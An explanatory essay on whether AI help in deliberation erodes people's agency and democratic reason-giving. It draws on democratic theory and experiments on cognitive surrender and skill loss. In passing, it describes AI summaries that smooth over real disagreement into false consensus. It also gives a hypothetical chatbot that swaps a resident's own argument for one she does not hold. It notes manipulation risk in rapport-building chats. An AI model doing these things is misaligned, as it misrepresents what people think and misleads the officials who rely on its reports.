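# Does AI-mediated deliberation erode human agency and democratic reason-giving?

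## What is AI-mediated deliberation, and what could it erode?

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons about what to do together and may change their minds. Suppose a town council has to decide whether to clear a forest at the edge of town and build housing there. Renters want cheaper homes, neighbours want somewhere to walk, and an ecologist worries about flooding once the trees are gone. The council could decide by a show of hands, which doesn't require residents to explain their views. Deliberation requires reason-giving, which means that residents offer considerations others can examine and are ready to defend them.

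In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system does some of this work by informing people, drafting their words, summarising what a group thinks or speaking in someone's place. The system is nearly always a large language model (LLM), which is trained to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Critics worry that such help weakens people's ability to judge for themselves and to reason with each other. This worry covers several losses, and one can occur without the others.

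Deliberation is demanding even without AI. According to *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), its theorists require that participants know the relevant facts, have about the same chance to speak and be heard, and put the common good ahead of strategic advantage. People must also be able to trace the outcome back to the discussion. The best-known attempt to meet these demands is the citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected residents who hear evidence, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Ireland set one up in 2016. But assemblies are slow and expensive, and they reach only a small share of the population. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a public consultation on how the United States should allocate donor kidneys. It took 20 years and produced a new formula weighing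 ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised.

The political scientist James Fishkin describes the underlying difficulty as a trilemma between political equality, broad participation and real deliberation. A referendum on the forest would give every resident an equal vote without requiring anyone to think hard about the issue. Members of an assembly would deliberate, but most of the town wouldn't take part. Much of the interest in AI comes from the hope that it could ease this trade-off.

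Good deliberation also doesn't have to end in consensus, with everyone settling on the same option for the forest. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, argue that people can still differ in their values, beliefs and preferences and reach a meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the options. A meta-consensus can be normative, when the renter and the dog walker each accept that the other's concern is legitimate. It can be epistemic, when both treat the ecologist's flood estimate and the builder's rival figure as credible enough to argue about. It can also concern preferences, when they agree on what the options are, such as clearing the whole forest, clearing a third of it, or building on the old rail yard. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that the content of a meta-consensus and how it came about need close attention.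 For example, agreement on the options is worth little if it exists only because nobody mentioned the rail yard.

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues later turned part of this idea into a survey measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, which tracks how consistently a group's agreement on considerations matches its agreement on options. The index rose during discussion in the vast majority of 19 forums. Niemeyer and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason about politics may be dormant in everyday life but that the right conditions readily activate it. This distinction matters for AI because a system can help residents sign the same paragraph about the forest while leaving them no clearer about why they disagreed.

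### The roles AI can play

AI's most familiar role in deliberation is advising one person. A resident asks a chatbot what clearing the forest would do to rents, or whether the flood estimate is sound. Tessler and colleagues distinguish an assistant that helps someone learn about the issue and test assumptions from a coach that asks clarifying questions until the person can put a view into words. A ghostwriter goes further and writes for the person, so a resident who types "I'm against it, write to the council" gets four polished paragraphs. Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one exchanges that build rapport add to the risk of manipulation.

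An AI mediator collects what the people in a group say and drafts statements for the group, while the people stay involved. The best-studied example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues sketch how this might work for 1,000 residents deliberating over a local issue. The residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, then among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. This is a proposal, and the experiments behind it used groups of up to five.

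A resident who works nights might send an AI representative, an agent that takes part on behalf of a particular absent person. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for such agents. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and can join discussions on its own while the user is away. The user can later inspect, correct or withdraw what the agent wrote.

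Simulated deliberation replaces the residents with AI agents. The council could give several hundred agents the ages, jobs and incomes of its townspeople and have them argue about the forest. Researchers mostly use such simulations to test hypotheses or explore what might happen. Low and colleagues point out that the people being simulated have no way to see, approve or correct how they are portrayed.

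Finally, AI can sort and summarise public comments for officials. Weinberg reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a highly contested land-use issue. He says a city government could not previously have handled that many in such depth.

These roles combine easily. One model may draft a resident's letter to the council, and another may reduce it to half a line in the summary the council receives, possibly without anyone having read the letter carefully.

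### How many people ask AI for advice

Some of these roles are used far more than others. Habermolt had 159 agents when Low and colleagues wrote about it, while ordinary chatbots are widely used. In an Elon University poll in May 2026, 65% of US adults said they had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 82% had used AI to look up information and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

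Politics is a small part of chatbot use. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed in mid-October, shortly before the midterm elections, were using chatbots for election information. That figure probably understates how often AI touches political opinion, because the question would miss a resident who asks a chatbot about a forest or about housing policy in general, and none of these surveys measured deliberation.

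They did not measure delegation either. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) reserves that word for a stronger form of reliance, in which someone uses an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought. A resident delegates if she asks an AI whether the forest should go and votes on the answer, but not if she only asks how many homes would fit on the site. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that the evidence is too thin to establish how widespread delegation is, because most studies record intentions, willingness or self-reported use. They also cite older research on automation in which people ignored or rejected machine advice, sometimes after seeing it fail.

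In the Elon poll, 39% of LLM users said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. This is the closest any of the polls comes to measuring delegation. It deserves some weight because people rarely volunteer an unflattering habit. But the users were judging themselves, across all topics, and nobody observed their decisions. Someone who worries about depending on a chatbot may check its answers more carefully than someone who has never thought about it.

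### Three claims about erosion

"AI erodes human agency" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One version is a loss of ownership, in which a particular judgement or act is not the person's own. For example, the resident asks a chatbot to make her letter more persuasive. It replaces her point about flooding with one about property values, which she does not care about, and she sends the letter. According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, LLMs also carry values from their training and from companies' design decisions, and users who take an answer for neutral information may adopt those values without noticing. This version includes situational disempowerment, a term for being led to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not one's own or to actions against one's values. To establish a loss of ownership, a researcher has to compare what the person said or did with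 what she would endorse on reflection. Evidence that AI changes people's opinions is not enough, because a neighbour's good argument can change them too, and a resident who accepts it after thinking it over has made the new view her own.

The capacity version claims that reliance on AI wears down deliberative capacity, which is the ability to weigh evidence, give reasons, listen and reach a judgement without AI. Testing this means measuring people's performance after researchers have taken the AI away, preferably more than once and against a comparison group that never had it. The quality of a letter can neither prove nor refute the claim. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno wrote in June 2026 that there was almost no systematic study of how repeated delegation affects autonomous deliberation. If Niemeyer and colleagues are right that political reasoning depends heavily on conditions, a poor result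 on an unaided test may also reflect a poor setting rather than a loss of ability.

The institutional version of the claim is that institutions stop depending on people's reasons, whether or not residents' own thinking changes. The test is whether the council would have decided differently if the residents had given different reasons. The evidence is in procedures and records: who read the submissions, whether officials replied to objections, and whether a strong argument could still have stopped the plan. A human signature on the decision is weak evidence that their reasons mattered. As Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno observe, a person who has no time or incentive to contest a machine's framing and default option can become a rubber stamp while formally remaining in charge.

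Each loss can occur without the others. A resident submits a chatbot's letter without reading it, but a week later she argues her real view well at a public meeting, and the councillors listen. That one act was not hers, but her abilities and her standing with the council are intact. Another resident has worked through every local issue with an AI for ten years. She questions it, rejects what she disagrees with and stands behind each conclusion, and the council takes her letters seriously, but she can no longer make sense of a planning report without the AI. In another town, the residents think and write for themselves, but the council ignores their letters and votes based on a simulated public.

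The losses may also reinforce each other. People who learn that nobody reads their letters have less reason to write careful ones, and people who are out of practice at writing them may not protest when the council stops asking for their views. Both steps are plausible, but each would need to be tested separately.

### Displacement

Displacement occurs when AI takes over judging or reason-giving that people used to do, while the outward process continues. For example, a council still invites comments, receives letters and puts a report to a vote. Organisers usually check how many comments came in, how clear the report is and whether participants approve of the result. These measures don't show who did the reasoning. A well-argued letter used to be fair evidence that somebody had thought about the matter, but it is much weaker evidence now that AI can write one on request.

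In Weinberg's hypothetical case, a state government receives 15,000 responses on healthcare in three languages, and an AI turns them into a five-page report with four themes. The theme "access and affordability" hides many Spanish-speaking respondents' concern about care for undocumented residents. The report also presents a real split over whether to put rural clinics or urban hospitals first as broad support for more healthcare infrastructure. Neither the participants nor the organisers can easily detect these distortions, because they have no practical way to check the summary against so many responses. Weinberg says that AI summaries have a documented tendency to smooth over disagreement. In this case, the summary creates a false consensus and also keeps officials from learning what people disagreed about, which a meta-consensus would have identified.

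Something similar can happen in research. *AI Sprints* (2025), an essay on working with LLMs, describes handing software problems to a model that kept recommending increasingly broken code. Broken code eventually fails visibly. But when researchers hand over analytical decisions, the essay warns, their theory can drift, without any visible error, towards frameworks that dominate the model's training data. This is one researcher's reflection, and it applies to politics by analogy, but the analogy is close because a political opinion can also drift without any visible error.

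There is a little experimental evidence that people can approve of a process that engages them less. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide a budget for AI safety using three methods: joining a discussion themselves, sending an AI representative, and giving their input to a single AI that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, but representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Yet participants revised their own policy views less when an agent spoke for them than when they spoke themselves. That is not always a loss, but an organiser who asked only about satisfaction and fairness would have missed it. The study measured policy discussion directly, but it has a large limitation. Even in the direct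 version, each person's discussion partners were AI agents, so the study cannot show what people lose when they stop talking to each other.

Displacement also requires that people were doing the reasoning before. A night-shift worker who would never have come to the meeting loses no contribution when an AI agent speaks for her, and she may start to follow the issue. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI can make it easier to take part without substituting machine judgement for human choice, though it counts over-reliance among the problems to solve. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are more worried, but they also insist on asking what the baseline is and for whom. A council that replaces a well-attended meeting with a simulation displaces its residents' reasoning, but one that uses AI to read letters no official had time to open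 may bring more of that reasoning to the vote.

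## Why does it matter that people give their own reasons?

Displacement is a loss only if it matters who does the reasoning. If the council needs only a good argument about the forest, a chatbot's may serve as well as a resident's. But democratic theorists say that reason-giving serves three purposes: finding better answers, justifying decisions to the people who must live with them, and educating citizens. An AI that supplies the reasons affects each purpose differently.

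### Finding better answers

Estlund (2008) argues in *Democratic Authority* that fairness alone can't explain why democracy is valuable. Flipping a coin would also give all residents the same influence over the result, since none of them would have any, and it would cost much less than an election. People want a procedure that takes account of their views partly because they expect those views to be a more intelligent guide than a coin toss. Estlund makes a modest claim for democracy. He thinks it does better than chance, and better than any other procedure that people with different reasonable outlooks could all accept.

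In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) goes further and argues that on most political questions a whole group is likely to be smarter than any smaller set of members picked in advance. She attributes this to cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people picture a problem, look for solutions and predict effects. Drawing on mathematical results by Lu Hong and Scott Page, she argues that this diversity matters more than average ability when people solve a problem by talking it through. In her example, the film *Twelve Angry Men*, one juror's vague doubt starts a discussion, and the jurors' different ways of looking at the evidence lead them away from a mistaken guilty verdict.

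When a group just averages its members' estimates, ability and diversity matter equally, because the squared error of the average equals the mean of the members' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose clearing the forest would put 20 homes at risk of flooding, and one resident guesses 14 and another 30. Their squared errors are 36 and 100, which average 68, and the variance of their guesses is 64. Their average guess is 22, which is off by two, so its squared error is 4, the difference between 68 and 64.

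Now suppose both residents ask the same chatbot, and it tells them 28. The mean squared error falls slightly, from 68 to 64, so by that measure the residents have become more accurate on average. But the variance is now zero, so their joint estimate is off by eight, and the group is less accurate than before.

This loss depends on people consulting similar models and accepting what they are told. Landemore warns that majority rule amplifies any mistakes that citizens share, and a popular chatbot is a new source of shared mistakes. She also assumes that including more people usually, though not always, brings in more ways of thinking. A thousand residents who rely on one model might have fewer perspectives among them than ten who don't. Apart from any concerns about AI, *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017) criticizes her argument for relying too heavily on Hong and Page's results.

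An AI can also add to a group's diversity. If nobody in town has thought of building on the old rail yard and a chatbot suggests it, the discussion improves. Where the idea came from doesn't matter for finding answers.

### Justifying decisions to the people they bind

A council's decision binds people who opposed it, so neighbours can lose a forest however they voted. Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, argue that decision-makers therefore owe these people reasons that they can understand and that no one looking for fair terms of cooperation could reasonably reject. Majority support alone is not a sufficient reason. The decision holds for now, but it stays open to challenge.

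Gutmann and Thompson credit the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, more than anyone else, with reviving this way of thinking. Habermas argues that legitimacy comes from the judgement people reach together through disciplined public discussion, not from raw popular will. In *The Synthetic Public*, Feofanov (2026) summarises his position as the view that norms are valid only if all participants could agree on them in a rational discussion where only the better argument carries force. Cohen (1989) applied the idea to institutions in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, arguing that they are legitimate to the extent that they make room for free public reasoning among equals.

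None of this rules out reasons that an AI wrote. Much of the evidence in politics is technical, and Gutmann and Thompson allow citizens to rely on experts under two conditions. The experts must explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, and citizens must have independent grounds for trusting them, such as a good track record or a system in which experts check each other's work. An AI's flood assessment could meet both conditions.

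Problems arise when the stated reasons for a decision are no longer the real ones. Gutmann and Thompson discuss the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US government defended the war by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The public argument did not stop the war, but because the government had committed itself to a reason, critics could later show that the reason was false and question the government's judgement. Suppose instead that a council picks a developer's plan for reasons it keeps private, then asks a chatbot for the most persuasive defence. Residents could refute every paragraph without addressing the council's actual reasons. A press officer could always have written such a defence, but AI makes it easy to produce one for every decision.

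### Standing behind a reason

The philosopher Robert Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can hold her to. Listeners keep score of what each speaker is committed to and what she is entitled to claim. A resident who says that clearing the forest will flood Mill Road is also committed to what follows from it, for example that new flats there would need flood defences. A neighbour may ask how she knows. If she can point to the ecologist's report, she is entitled to her claim and others may build on it. Otherwise she ought to withdraw it, and people will stop taking her word if she keeps making claims she can't support.

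*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies this account to LLMs. A model's output can enter a conversation, but the model takes on no commitment by producing it. People decide whether the output is correct and whether it counts as a reason, and they answer for what happens when someone acts on it. Fenoglio argues that more capable models won't change this, because commitment is a position in a social practice, not a skill.

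Chatbots defend their claims when challenged, often more fluently than a resident could, and they also take claims back. Fenoglio argues that this behaviour is not enough to make them committed speakers, because a committed speaker can also suffer sanctions and lose standing. The chatbot that misled one resident about Mill Road faces no sanction and loses no standing when it talks to the next.

This reply is only partly convincing. People do keep a kind of score on AI: they trust a model less after it has misled them, and they can take its maker to court. But the company bears the consequences, as the maker of a faulty thermometer would. Fenoglio also says that no behaviour could satisfy the criterion, so no experiment could count against it. He leaves open whether future institutions could put AI systems in a position to take on commitments. The claim that an LLM can't stand behind a reason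 is therefore best supported as a description of the role people give LLMs today.

A person who adopts a model's text can take responsibility for it, even if the model can't. Politicians deliver speeches that other people wrote, and voters still hold them to what they said. Brandom's account supports this, since making a claim in public creates the commitment, whoever wrote it. But signing a text doesn't by itself entitle the signer to its claims.

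Suppose the resident reads out a chatbot's argument at the public meeting, and the neighbour asks whether a drainage pond would solve the flooding. If the resident answers, concedes the point, or says she needs to think about it, she has made the argument hers, and the other residents seem to have lost nothing. But if all she can do is type the question into her phone and read out the reply, the neighbour is arguing with the chatbot through her. She has to know what her claim depends on and what would make her give it up, but she does not have to be able to redo the hydrology, because nobody asks that of people who rely on experts.

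A person can stand behind reasons an AI wrote, but she has to think them through first, which is some of the work the AI was supposed to save. Officials have less excuse than residents for skipping that work, because a councillor's vote binds the whole town, while a resident who sends a letter she hasn't thought about only adds one weak reason to the debate.

### Educating citizens

Mill (1861), in *On Representative Government*, wanted every citizen to have a voice in government and, "at least occasionally", to take an actual part by holding some public function. One of his reasons was that this service educates people morally, because they have to weigh interests other than their own and judge by the general good. Pateman (1970), in *Participation and Democratic Theory*, made education the main function of participation. She argued that by taking part, people practice democratic procedures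 and develop political efficacy, the sense that they can influence public affairs, and that both make them better able to participate again. She gave the workplace a central role because people spend so much of their lives there and learn to manage shared affairs by running it together.

When the purpose of giving reasons is to practice reasoning, it matters a great deal who does it. A chatbot that writes a resident's letter to the council may improve the council's decision, but it gives her no practice. A chatbot that makes her state and test her own argument might give her more practice than she would otherwise get. Experiments that measure how well people reason without AI could show which effect is stronger.

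The educative argument also depends on the factual claim that taking part in deliberation makes people more capable. If it doesn't, they lose no education when an AI takes over their part, and this objection to using AI fails.

Pateman pointed to research linking participatory settings, especially workplaces, with a stronger sense of efficacy, but she admitted that there was too little information about workplaces where employees shared in both everyday and top-level decisions to test her theory properly. More direct evidence comes from citizens' assemblies and similar forums. *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* (DemocracyNext, 2026) summarises studies in which participants afterwards showed more tolerance of other people's political views, trust in fellow citizens, political efficacy and political engagement. It also cites Van der Does and Jacquet (2021), who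 report that participants talk more about politics with family and colleagues, and a 2024 study by Fishkin and colleagues that followed participants over time and suggests that effects on their interest, engagement and policy views persist.

These studies were of real political deliberation, so they are more relevant than most evidence in this field. But DemocracyNext promotes such assemblies, and its summary doesn't give the size of the effects or how many months they lasted. The findings also don't show what happens when an AI takes over part of the work.

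Self-selection weakens the evidence further. Organisers invite people at random, but those who accept are probably already more interested in politics or more confident. If researchers compare participants with the general public afterwards, they may be measuring a difference that existed before the assembly. Comparing the same people before and after avoids that mistake, but it still can't show how an assembly would affect people who declined the invitation. They might gain less, or they might gain more because they start from a lower level. A stronger design would use a lottery to decide who attends from a group of people who had all agreed to come.

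The workplace evidence has the same weakness, since confident people may look for jobs that give them a say. Pateman partly answers this objection by arguing that if political apathy were simply a matter of character, it should be about equally common in all social classes, but it is concentrated among people of lower socio-economic status. This is good evidence that circumstances shape political confidence, but it does not show that a lack of participation is the circumstance responsible.

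Confidence is also different from skill. Trust, interest and efficacy are attitudes, and a resident can feel sure that the council will listen to her without being any better at judging a flood estimate. The Deliberative Reason Index comes closer to measuring skill, but Niemeyer and colleagues, who saw scores rise during discussions, credit good conditions with activating an ability that people already had.

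That interpretation poses a problem for the educative argument. DemocracyNext compares deliberative abilities to muscles, which grow with exercise and waste away without it. If Niemeyer and colleagues are right, people may reason well in an assembly because the setting is good, then go home with much the same abilities as before. There is fair evidence that participants gain confidence and interest, some of it lasting, but much weaker evidence of a lasting gain in reasoning ability.

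### What if an AI made better decisions?

Suppose an AI had advised towns for decades, and its policies had reliably turned out better than the ones people chose themselves. Would anything be missing if a town council simply did what the AI recommended?

If a machine could make better decisions without people giving their own reasons, instrumentalists, who value democracy only for its results, would have to accept that nothing is lost. Landemore's argument lets them deny that a machine would decide better, since she holds that the group as a whole is the most reliable knower. But she compares the many with smaller groups of people, so her argument doesn't guarantee that the many will also outperform a machine.

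Instrumentalists can give a better reply by asking how anyone would know that the policies were better. The town can count flooded homes, but it also has to weigh walks in the woods against lower rents, and residents disagree about that. Some people have to choose the standard and keep checking the AI against it, and they need to be able to judge for themselves. This is a reason to preserve the ability to reason, but only in as many people as the checking requires.

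Gutmann and Thompson describe a case in which officials followed a calculation. In the early 1990s Oregon had to decide which treatments to fund under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Trying to do the most good with a limited budget, a state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by costs and benefits. The list placed capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list, and most observers thought the new one was better. The discussions also raised the question, not on the agenda, of why only poor people should face rationing. When legislators saw which treatments they would have to cut, they found more money.

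An instrumentalist can say that the first list was a bad calculation and that a good AI would have produced a better one. Gutmann and Thompson think the consultation also mattered because it showed respect for the people the decision would bind. Without it, that respect would have been lost "however correct or just the policy might have been". Their example is imperfect, because the poor residents whom the policy affected most were missing from the process. They also accept that a procedure that kept producing bad decisions would hardly express respect for anyone. So if an AI's policies would save thousands of lives, their argument shows that something would be lost by handing over the decision, but not that this loss would outweigh the lives saved.

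Estlund objects on different grounds. He argues that knowing what should be done does not give anyone the right to rule, and he calls the contrary belief the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He compares democracy to a jury trial. After a properly conducted trial, the jailer must hold the convicted and everyone else must leave the acquitted alone, even when the verdict is wrong. The trial has this authority because its procedure tends to get things right and because people with different reasonable outlooks can accept it. More accurate procedures may exist but lack authority because reasonable people doubt them.

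An AI would therefore need a record so good that no reasonable resident could dispute it. Estlund conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement could meet this test, but a long run of visible successes would make that conjecture harder to defend. The conjecture seems safest on questions like the value of the forest, where residents don't agree on what success would be.

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that making good decisions is only one of six purposes of democracy. It also affirms that citizens are equals, lets them authorise and control those who act for them, and lets them take part in public life. It gives losers a reason to accept defeat and lets people change their views by engaging with those who disagree.

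Lazar and Manuali are especially concerned with the people who lose a decision. Anyone can understand a majority vote and see that they lost, but an LLM's verdict is opaque and probably not reproducible, and people with a lot at stake would have an incentive to manipulate the model. They conclude that LLMs should not be used in formal decisions, but could help citizens find information and follow public debate. They also doubt that AI agents standing in for citizens would decide better, because political conflict brings out hidden information and new ideas often come from people who are active in public life.

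Their objection is strong against an AI that decides, but weaker against one that proposes a plan for residents to vote on, since anyone can still count the votes. The main concern is then whether the voters understand the plan. DemocracyNext considers a case where a tool produces a measurably better recommendation, which participants understand but could not have come up with themselves, and sees no single answer to whether they should accept it. On Brandom's account, these participants can still stand behind the recommendation because they know the reasons for it. But residents who vote for a plan only because the AI has been right before can give the neighbours who lose the forest no reason beyond the AI's track record.

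Letting an AI make a political decision also differs from letting it drive a car. A passenger who has chosen the destination loses little by letting the AI choose the route. In politics, people often disagree about the goal, and they may not notice until they see the results. Oregon's commission could treat its ranking of medical treatments as a technical task until the public saw that it had put tooth caps ahead of appendectomies.

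## Does leaning on AI weaken people's own reasoning?

Critics worry that people who rely on AI slowly lose the ability to notice bad results, such as a calculation that puts tooth caps ahead of appendectomies. In their account, a resident hands a chatbot part of a task, such as comparing two flood estimates for the forest, and checks its answers less because they are usually good. She then gets less practice at comparing estimates, so she becomes worse at it or gives up sooner when she has to work alone. Because working alone now feels harder, she turns to the chatbot more often.

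Experiments show that people often accept an AI's wrong answers, and that on some tasks they do worse just after losing access to it. There is less evidence of lasting harm, and most of it comes from students. That lower skill in turn leads to more reliance is still a hypothesis. Nearly all of this research used mathematics, puzzles or other tasks with a right answer. None of it measured political deliberation, so any conclusion about citizens is an inference.

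### How often people check

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool while still judging the result. The resident offloads when she has a chatbot convert two rainfall figures into the same unit and then compares them herself. Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term and reports three experiments with 1,372 participants.

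Each participant solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The first answer that comes to mind in these puzzles is wrong, and finding the right one takes some thought. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Participants with access to AI could chat with an assistant beside each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. If participants checked its answers, the wrong ones should have done little harm.

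In the first experiment, people did worse with wrong answers from an AI assistant than with no assistant. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with AI solved 71.0% when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong, people with AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for people working alone.

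Secondary accounts of this research report that people accepted either 80% or 73% of the assistant's wrong answers. Both figures are in the paper, and both count only the puzzles where participants opened the chat. The higher figure (79.8%) is from the first experiment, and the lower one (73.2%) is from all three experiments together. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles where the assistant was wrong, so they consulted it and followed its mistake on about 42% of those puzzles.

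Even that number overstates the harm, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, since access to the assistant was assigned at random. If the whole drop came from puzzles where people opened the chat, the assistant's wrong answers lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points, which is a large effect but far smaller than 80%.

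It is also hard to tell surrender from honest persuasion, because a participant who thinks about the assistant's explanation and is wrongly convinced gives the same answer as one who just copies the assistant. Trusting the assistant may have been sensible, since participants had little reason to expect it to be wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy.

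Their third experiment shows that people can be more selective about AI advice. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When the assistant they consulted was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without the money or the feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious of the assistant. But they still adopted most of the wrong answers, and a resident who asks a chatbot about the forest gets neither the money nor the feedback. The design also can't separate the effects of the two.

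The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who regularly used the assistant got 71.3% right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. A councillor with ten minutes to read a planning report might therefore decide much better with a reliable AI than without one.

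These experiments are good evidence that people check too little when an AI is available. They can't show that people reason worse afterwards, because Shaw and Nave did not set out to compare lasting ability after a period of AI use.

### Taking the AI away

To find out whether leaning on AI weakens people's own reasoning, researchers need to test them without AI, ideally again later to distinguish a lasting loss from a temporary one. A comparison group matters because scores can also change through practice, tiredness or boredom.

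*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants recruited online. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, and the other worked without it. The assistant had the solutions in advance, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues use skipping to measure persistence.

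| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved, AI group vs. control | Final problems skipped, AI group vs. control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 0.57 vs. 0.74 | 0.20 vs. 0.11 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 0.71 vs. 0.77 | 0.10 vs. 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 vs. 0.89 | 0.08 vs. 0.01 |

The AI group did worse every time, and all of these differences are statistically significant except the rise in skipping in the second experiment.

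The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants in the AI group could have the AI solve those problems for them. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more participants who were weak at fractions in the AI group.

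Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy fractions before anyone had AI, and the exclusion rates came out nearly equal. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples and removed it at the same point as the assistant, so both groups lost a source of help. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 percentage points to six. Among people who had solved all three easy fractions, the gap was seven points. Six or seven points is therefore the better estimate for fractions.

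The third experiment comes closer to deliberation. Each problem presented two short texts and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. In one of the final problems, an analyst predicts that a new bus lane will slow most commuters down in its first year, while two economists argue that such lanes are worthwhile over several years, as riders and traffic signals adjust. The right answer is that the economists would ask the analyst whether the delays last. Following a disagreement like this is part of what residents do when they argue about a forest, but participants didn't have to hold a view of their own or defend it to anyone. With 168 people, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

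Some of the apparent loss of ability is a loss of effort. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and in each experiment the gap in skipping is about half as large as the gap in solving, so up to half of the shortfall may come from people who didn't try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel slow. They add that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them directly.

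Missed practice could explain the other half. By the time of the final problems, the control group had spent about ten minutes practising fractions and seeing the correct solution after each mistake. Many people in the AI group had skipped that practice, so they may have failed to improve rather than become worse. This matters a great deal for a pupil learning fractions, but it isn't evidence that AI weakens an ability people already have. Practice is a weaker explanation for the reading results, because adults are unlikely to become much better readers in ten minutes.

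Liu and colleagues also asked participants in the second experiment how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't causal, so it doesn't establish that asking for hints is harmless.

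Their own numbers support the warning. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, although neither group had relied on AI. The non-users were probably more skilled or motivated from the start, in ways that three easy fraction problems could not reveal. The same could be true of people who ask for hints.

All three experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately after participants lost access to the AI. The experiments can't show whether the effect would be gone by the next morning or would build up over years of daily use.

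### Weeks, months and years

In the best longer-term experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on an exam without AI, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026). A version of the AI that guided students instead of just answering avoided most of this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), an overview of such research.

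Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside experiments, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to manipulate a plot on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. In placement tests, time spent on word problems fell only when nobody was supervising. This is the strongest evidence that AI reduces practice in ordinary life.

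They also found signs of lower skill. On supervised tests, college students' odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A 60% chance of solving one would drop to about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were getting help.

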